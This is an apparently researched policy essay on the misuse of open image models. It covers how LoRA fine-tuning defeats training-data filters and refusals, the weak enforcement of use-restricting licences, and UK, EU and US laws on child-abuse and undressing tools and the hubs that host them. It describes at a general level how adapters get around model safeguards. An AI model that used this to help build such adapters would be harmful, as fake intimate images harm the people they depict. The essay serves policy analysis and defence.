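Neither refusals nor filtering can stop someone from making a model of a real person, because they already have the photographs that supply the information fine-tuning adds to the base model. A colleague's photographs are often on Instagram, whereas rebuilding expert knowledge of viruses may cost many thousands of dollars.

Creţu and colleagues tested this with the Pokémon character Sprigatito. By their account, the character first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained, so they used that version to stand in for a model with a perfect filter. Prompts and detailed descriptions never made the model draw Sprigatito. After the team trained a LoRA adapter on 200 pictures, 87 of 100 images showed the character wearing glasses, as requested.

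The base model had already learned what cats and glasses look like, and Sprigatito resembles a cat. The test is therefore a good guide to adding one more face to a model that can already draw faces, but a weaker guide for a model trained without pictures of people. Creţu and colleagues mention an earlier model whose developers had removed all such pictures and then could not prompt it to draw anyone, which would make it useless for most illustration.

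Their main experiments concern a narrower filter, which some child-safety groups recommend, that removes pictures of children from data that also contains adult sexual content. For ethical and legal reasons, the team tested whether filtered models could produce a child wearing glasses. The best automatic detector found only 94% of the children in the data. With one of the two datasets they used, 12 prompts were enough for a 95% chance of success. If each prompt has the same chance r, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

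1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

so a result of 12 means that each prompt worked about 22% of the time. Fine-tuning removed most of the remaining difficulty. When the team adapted models to a particular child, filtering made no measurable difference to the results. They conclude that filters of this kind offer limited protection for closed models and none for open ones.

To make a fake nude, a model has to depict both a particular person and a nude body. A developer can still filter nudity out of the training data, but one good adapter for nude bodies works with every person depicted, even though the maker has to train a new adapter for each person's likeness. Once somebody publishes a nudity adapter, as the maker of Nudify XL did on Civitai, the filter adds almost no work for each new victim.

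Filtering nudity from training data probably does more to prevent casual misuse than determined misuse. An image editor trained on few nude images may produce a poor result when a visitor asks it to undress someone, and many visitors to a free web page won't look for an adapter.

### Licences that forbid certain uses

Developers can also forbid harmful uses in the licence. Stable Diffusion, Llama and Gemma all came with such terms. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) found that image generators were the most common type of model to carry them, mainly because of Stable Diffusion.

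McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Almost 650,000 had a licence. About 12% of those licences restricted use, and 61.5% were standard open-source licences. Roughly 79,000 models, under 5% of those examined, therefore had use restrictions.

McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as increasing, which is true of the number of restricted models. An earlier count put their share at over 20% around January 2024, when 174,163 models had licences, which implies at least 35,000 restricted models at that time. If both percentages refer to licensed models, the number of restricted models roughly doubled in about 16 months, while their share fell by around two fifths.

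These licences are difficult to enforce against fine-tunes because the developer has to find the fine-tune, show which base model it came from and learn how people use it. Uploaders often replace a restrictive licence with a permissive one or don't name the parent model at all. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking". Software that scans code can detect a restricted model inside a product, but it can't show what users ask the product to do.

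Developers also have little to gain from enforcing a licence's use restrictions. The woman in a fake nude suffers the harm, but the licence is an agreement between the developer and the person who downloaded the model, so she usually can't enforce it herself. Cases of a developer enforcing these restrictions against the maker of a fine-tune are hard to find.

Licence terms can work better on companies than on anonymous uploaders. When Stability AI banned sexually explicit uses in July 2025, Civitai, which was easy to identify and had a business to protect, removed Stability's core models from its online generator. Moonshot's licence for K3 also seems to be aimed at such companies. According to TechInformed, it requires large companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, and products above a certain size to display its branding. Moonshot can check whether a well-known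 service follows those terms.

This suggests a modest use for licences. They give a developer grounds to complain to a hub or hosting company, which can then remove a model or stop running it. They do little to restrain someone who has already downloaded the file.

### Lawful users and rival models

Filtering also affects people who mean no harm. Stable Diffusion 2 was worse at portraits because its filter was too broad. In Creţu and colleagues' experiments, removing pictures of children made it harder to generate young women from the prompts "woman" or "mother" and, with one of the two datasets, to generate playgrounds. Moonshot itself argues that open models help defenders inspect old software that rarely gets a security review, but filtering takes away some capabilities that both defenders and attackers use.

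More precise filters can reduce this side effect. Stability's looser threshold brought back many ordinary pictures of people. Rathi and Radford removed individual words and fragments instead of whole documents, so a biology article with one paragraph on medicine could stay in the data. For the same loss of medical ability, this did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology. In their largest models, it also held back medical learning by a factor of about 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing whole documents.

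Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model must understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse requests about it. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered ones. A developer can therefore combine data filtering with refusal training. A professional who needs the missing knowledge can often supply it in the prompt, as the open-book test showed.

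A precise filter doesn't help if users choose another model. People who disliked Stable Diffusion 2 could keep using version 1.5. Someone who wants an open model for hacking can pick DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which beat K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test. In both cases, the filter may have changed which model people used for harmful purposes without much reducing what they could do.

However, an older model becomes a weaker substitute as the technology improves. People who make models of real people quickly adopted Flux, which suggests they care about quality and would lose something if every new base model were harder to adapt. Filtering by one developer also has more effect when its model would otherwise be the best available. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have been well ahead of DeepSeek's model on the exploit test, and anyone could have downloaded it.

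Moonshot has adopted a rule along these lines. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company's stated goal is for its open models never to be better at hacking than every existing model. According to Maier, the company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This gives defenders some time to repair software with the closed models first. But the rule sets no upper limit on hacking ability, so it permits more dangerous open models as closed ones improve. K3.1 Pro complied even though it solved more than twice as many of the exploit tasks as K3.

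## Laws on abusive image models and the sites that host them

Most laws on abusive imagery were written to cover pictures. A fine-tuned model contains no pictures, so someone in Britain could previously own or sell a model built to produce child sexual abuse images without breaking the law, as long as they had no such images. The UK and the EU have now passed laws on the tools that make abusive images, while the main recent American law still covers only the images.

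### Models trained to produce child abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery and works to remove it, discovered in May 2023 that offenders were sharing a guide to building models from their own collections of abuse images. It later found a web page with links to models that reproduced the likeness of 128 named victims, according to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Such models can create new images of a child whose abuse ended years ago. Offenders also train models on children they know, and sell models to one another for "significant profits", according to the government. The factsheet gives no prices or sales figures.

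In June 2023, Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, and the Stanford Internet Observatory described offenders adapting open image models. Photorealistic AI images then made up less than 1% of the abuse files in the offender communities Thorn had sampled.

The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, a rise of 26,385% on the year before, which implies a 2024 figure of only 13. It also found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025.

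These figures depend partly on how hard the IWF looks, and they cover images and videos, not models. One fine-tune could produce thousands of images, and offenders may have made other images with general-purpose models. The figures are good evidence that the problem is growing, but they can't be used to work out how many abusive fine-tunes exist.

Laws against images are also harder to enforce when offenders can make new ones at will. British police keep a database of known abuse images, and border officers can scan a phone for matches in about 15 seconds, but a newly generated image has no match. Even if police delete an offender's images, the offender can use the model to make more. An offence that covers the model lets police act even if they find no images.

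### Which part of the chain each law covers

The laws differ in whether they apply to the person who trains a model, the model file, the hub that hosts it, the tool that runs it or the image it produces.

| Law | Person who fine-tunes | Model file | Hub | Running tool | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK offence on child-abuse image generators | Yes | Yes, including possession | If it knows about the file and doesn't remove it promptly | Yes | Older laws apply |
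| UK offences on undressing tools | Yes | Probably | Possibly, as a supplier | Yes | Separate laws apply |
| EU ban in the AI Act | If they offer a working system | Doubtful on its own | Usually not for other people's tools | Yes | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | No | After a notice, if illegal | Yes | After a notice, if illegal | After a notice, if illegal |
| US Take It Down Act | No | No | Must remove images on request | No | Yes |

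Many other countries' laws also focus on images. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, found that a range of jurisdictions punish distributing sexual deepfakes of adults, and that a smaller but growing number punish creating or requesting them. South Korea goes further than most, punishing creation with up to seven years in prison and possession or viewing with up to three.

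### The British offences

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images or "facilitating" their creation. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence could cover a LoRA adapter, a repackaged copy or a Space. The maximum sentence is five years.

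General image models fall outside this definition unless someone has adapted them for abuse. The government says the offence will not criminalise developers whose models other people misuse.

Combinations of adapters will be harder to prosecute. An offender might combine an adapter for drawing nude adults with one that a parent trained on a child's face to illustrate a bedtime story. The offence would cover a face adapter if prosecutors could show that its maker trained it for abuse, but they might not be able to tell that from the file alone. The offender would still be guilty under the older laws once he made an image.

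A hub commits no offence by storing a user's file if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. This exemption refers to storing information, so it may not protect a hub that also runs the model on its own computers.

The Act also creates an offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, for people who run, maintain or moderate an online service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse. This offence is suited to prosecuting people who run sites dedicated to abuse, since the operators of a general hub who overlook a harmful file would not have the necessary intention.

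The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but much of it did not take effect then. Datalaw, a legal training company, notes that a second group of provisions started on 29 June and that many offences still needed regulations before they could take effect. In August, the official text still listed the image-generator offence as not in force, with no start date.

UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reported that the UK's plan to ban undressing tools also became law through the Act. On 15 October the Home Office published guidance for police on the new offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). Police guidance usually appears when an offence is in force or close to it. The title suggests that the offences apply to people who make or distribute the tools. A separate offence in England and Wales covers people who use them. Bailie notes that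 a 2025 law made it a crime to intentionally create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consented.

### The EU ban

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. One covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The other covers systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without the person's explicit consent. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

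A provider breaks the rules by putting a system on the EU market whose purpose is to produce the forbidden material. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that a provider can also break them by releasing a system without reasonable safety measures, but only if the forbidden result is foreseeable and reproducible without "significant technical modification".

A Space called "nudifier" would clearly fail the test of purpose. A general photo editor could fail the other test, since most of the leading editors that AI Forensics tried on Hugging Face undressed a person after one plain request. The editor's maker could comply by adding a reliable check on prompts or output. The regulation also mentions filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and acting on reports of abuse.

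The ban is harder to apply to adapters because the AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, which also includes the parts that let someone use the model, such as an interface. An adapter on a download page is not a working system, so the ban is poorly suited to the models of real people that Civitai deleted in May 2025. If an adapter's maker also puts it in a Space, the ban can apply to the Space.

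Hobbyists may also fall outside the AI Act's ban. Under the Act, putting a system on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if the supplier charges nothing. A company that offers a free undressing app is clearly covered. A person who shares one anonymously and earns nothing from it has a better argument that the ban doesn't apply.

The ban on use has a similar gap. It applies to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who uses AI at home to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude is therefore probably not breaking this particular rule.

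Bouchaud and Semenzin explain that a 2024 EU directive requires member states to punish people who create sexual deepfakes and make them available to the public. The directive does not require member states to punish someone who creates such an image and keeps it private, although they may choose to.

Michael McNamara, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the ban, told reporters that the EU was now "stopping it at source" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). That is a fair description for commercial undressing apps but less accurate for adapters and hobbyists, which supplied most of the models of real people on Civitai.

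### Why the computing threshold misses small fine-tunes

The AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open models. Someone who modifies another developer's model can also become a provider. Guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025 set the threshold for this at one third of the computing used to train the original model. If the person can't find out that figure, they can use a third of 10²³ operations, because 10²³ is roughly where the guidelines begin to treat a model as general-purpose.

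Hawkins and colleagues found advice that 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card could be enough to train an adapter of a real person. Suppose the card performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is a generous figure for sustained training on such a card. The run would use

10¹⁴ × 900 seconds = 9 × 10¹⁶ operations

and the threshold would be

10²³ / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²² operations

The run falls short of the threshold by a factor of about 370,000, and the card would have to train for ten and a half years to reach it. Even if all 34,439 "Celebrity" models on Civitai counted as a single modification, at 15 minutes of training each, they would use less than a tenth of the required compute.

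Much heavier fine-tuning also falls short of the 33% threshold. O'Brien and colleagues tried to put dangerous biological knowledge back into a language model using about 0.06% as much text as the original training. Computing grows roughly in line with the amount of text, so their attempt used a similarly small share of the original computing.

This result is sensible given the rule's purpose, since a small company that adapts a model to answer customers' emails should not have to document it as if it had built the whole thing. But the threshold measures how much training someone did, while the harm of a fine-tune comes from what they trained it to do. Someone who did exceed the threshold would mainly have to document their change, which would do little for the woman the model depicts.

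The threshold has no bearing on the ban on undressing tools. A 15-minute fine-tune can still be part of a prohibited system.

### What hosts must do after a complaint

The EU's Digital Services Act is the law most relevant to hubs. It requires every hosting service to give people an easy electronic way to report illegal content. A report should explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location. The sender normally has to give a name and email address, but not when reporting child sexual abuse.

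A host is generally not liable for users' illegal content that it doesn't know about. A report counts as knowledge if it is clear enough for a careful host to see that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. The host must then act quickly or risk liability. If it removes the file, it must give the uploader reasons.

The new bans should make some reports more effective. Before December, someone who reported an undressing Space might have had to explain which national law it broke, but now they can point to an EU-wide prohibition. Reporting an adapter that reproduces an actress's likeness is still difficult if its sample pictures are modest, because it may be unclear whether the file itself breaks any law.

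Each report also covers only one location, and the Act bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor everything they store. This would have seriously limited the Act's usefulness against the 5,000 unlabelled copies of Civitai's models on Hugging Face.

The American Take It Down Act sets a firmer deadline but covers less. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have had to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Act also makes it a crime to publish such an image, or threaten to, including an AI-generated one that a reasonable person could not tell from a real photograph. The maximum sentence is two years for an image of an adult and three for an image of a child. The British Act contains a similar 48-hour duty, according to UKTN.

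If someone on a site like Civitai illustrated an adapter with a fake nude of a real woman, the Take It Down Act would let her have the picture removed within two days. The Act would not require the site to remove the adapter, and anyone who had downloaded it could still make another picture. She could have that one removed too if someone posted it, but the Act doesn't cover an image that its maker never publishes or threatens to publish.

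### Enforcement so far

The European Commission took its first steps on the day the ban began to apply, when it announced requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta (*EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). The Commission wants to know how they prevent undressing apps from spreading through their services. It made the requests under the Digital Services Act, so they concern how large platforms handle the apps, not whether a particular app breaks the AI Act.

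None of the four is a model hub. The Commission's choice is reasonable if most people get undressing apps from an app store, as it says they often do. But for now it leaves other authorities to deal with the supply of models. The Digital Services Act gives the Commission direct supervision of platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Hugging Face reports about 18 million users worldwide. The two figures may use different definitions of a user, but Hugging Face is probably well below the threshold.

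National authorities will enforce most of the ban on undressing tools. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for some systems, including those whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. A national authority would normally handle a hobbyist's Space built on someone else's model. People can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves. Fines can reach €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

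The ban is only days old, so the absence of fines doesn't show how well it works. A useful early measure would be the number of undressing tools on the main hubs before and after 2 December.

In 2025, Australia's eSafety obtained a change to Hugging Face's terms, the clearest concession a regulator has won from a hub so far. There are no public figures on whether Hugging Face has removed more models because of the change.

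### Unclear terms

The EU's safety test relies on words such as "reasonable", "adequate" and "significant". Under the regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. A company with lawyers can apply this standard, but the maker of a free photo editor may not know whether a filter that blocks 90% of abusive requests is good enough.

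The Commission is collecting comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so providers have to follow the ban for at least five weeks without final guidance. The case for broad wording is that a fixed list of safeguards would soon be out of date and would show people exactly what they had to get around.

The meaning of "significant technical modification" could matter most for open image models. Suppose a base model generates no nudity until a user adds an adapter. If adding the adapter counts as a significant modification, the base model's developer is not responsible for the result. If it doesn't, because loading an adapter takes a few clicks, a developer whose model is part of a working system might have to plan for every popular adapter. The first reading seems fairer to developers, but it leaves a common way of making fake nudes outside the safety test.

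In April, while the EU was still negotiating, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that a ban could go too far in the case of open-source AI. The group, which studies the social effects of automated systems, did not want providers who take suitable precautions to be held liable when someone else misuses or jailbreaks their system.

The final text addresses much of this concern. It requires providers to take reasonable precautions, and their duties to deal with later misuse depend on how they released the system, including whether they released it openly. This is realistic, since a developer can't fix a copy of the model on someone else's computer. But it also gives a company that keeps control of its model more duties after release than one that gives up control. A developer who wants fewer continuing duties could publish the weights, which would make abuse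 harder to stop.

Bouchaud and Semenzin note the opposite criticism, that the ban is too narrow. It applies only when an image shows intimate parts or explicit sexual activity. A tool that generates images of a colleague in a bikini or a humiliating pose could distress her and still be lawful under this rule. The regulation also exempts edits to an existing intimate image that don't make it more explicit, such as changing the background. Lawmakers limited the ban partly to protect free expression and ordinary uses such as virtual clothes fitting. National privacy and harassment laws can still apply to images the ban doesn't cover.

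### Lawful research

Researchers who study abusive models need to test them, but testing can be a crime. The British offence covers possession, so an academic who downloaded an abusive fine-tune to see how it worked could face prosecution once the offence is in force. The Act protects police work, the intelligence services and people who help Ofcom, the communications regulator, with its online safety duties, but it has no general exception for research.

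The government plans to fill part of this gap with a power to authorise suitable organisations to hold these models for purposes such as testing. The EU regulation also allows for testing whether a system complies with the ban on child abuse material, but only where national law provides a defence. For a team with members in two countries, the same test could be legal in one and a crime in the other.

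These limits already affect what researchers can measure. Creţu and colleagues had to use harmless pictures of children in place of abusive images, so their results depend on the assumption that the two behave alike.

Authorisation is safer than a general research exception, because any offender could claim to be doing research. It would work best if small universities and charities could get it as easily as large AI companies, which have less reason to publish embarrassing findings about their own models.

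### Hosts abroad

Hugging Face and Civitai are American companies, and many of their users are anonymous. The British image-generator offence applies to British nationals and companies even when they act abroad, but it gives prosecutors much less power over a foreign maker who uploads a file to a foreign site. The EU's rules apply to foreign companies that offer services in the EU, but it is difficult to collect a fine from a business with no office or money there.

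A foreign site can also obey a national law by blocking visitors from that country, as Civitai did in Britain in 2025. This probably reduced casual use there, but people in other countries could still use the site's models to make fake images of British women. By contrast, pressure from payment companies earlier that year led Civitai to delete its models of real people for everyone.

National laws have more influence over large hubs that want to do business in Europe. Hugging Face has customers there and a pending sale to Nvidia, so it has a lot to lose from a serious breach. The public archive that 4chan users relied on has no comparable business to protect. To limit access to such a site, authorities would probably have to act against companies it depends on, such as its hosting provider, or against its users in their own countries.
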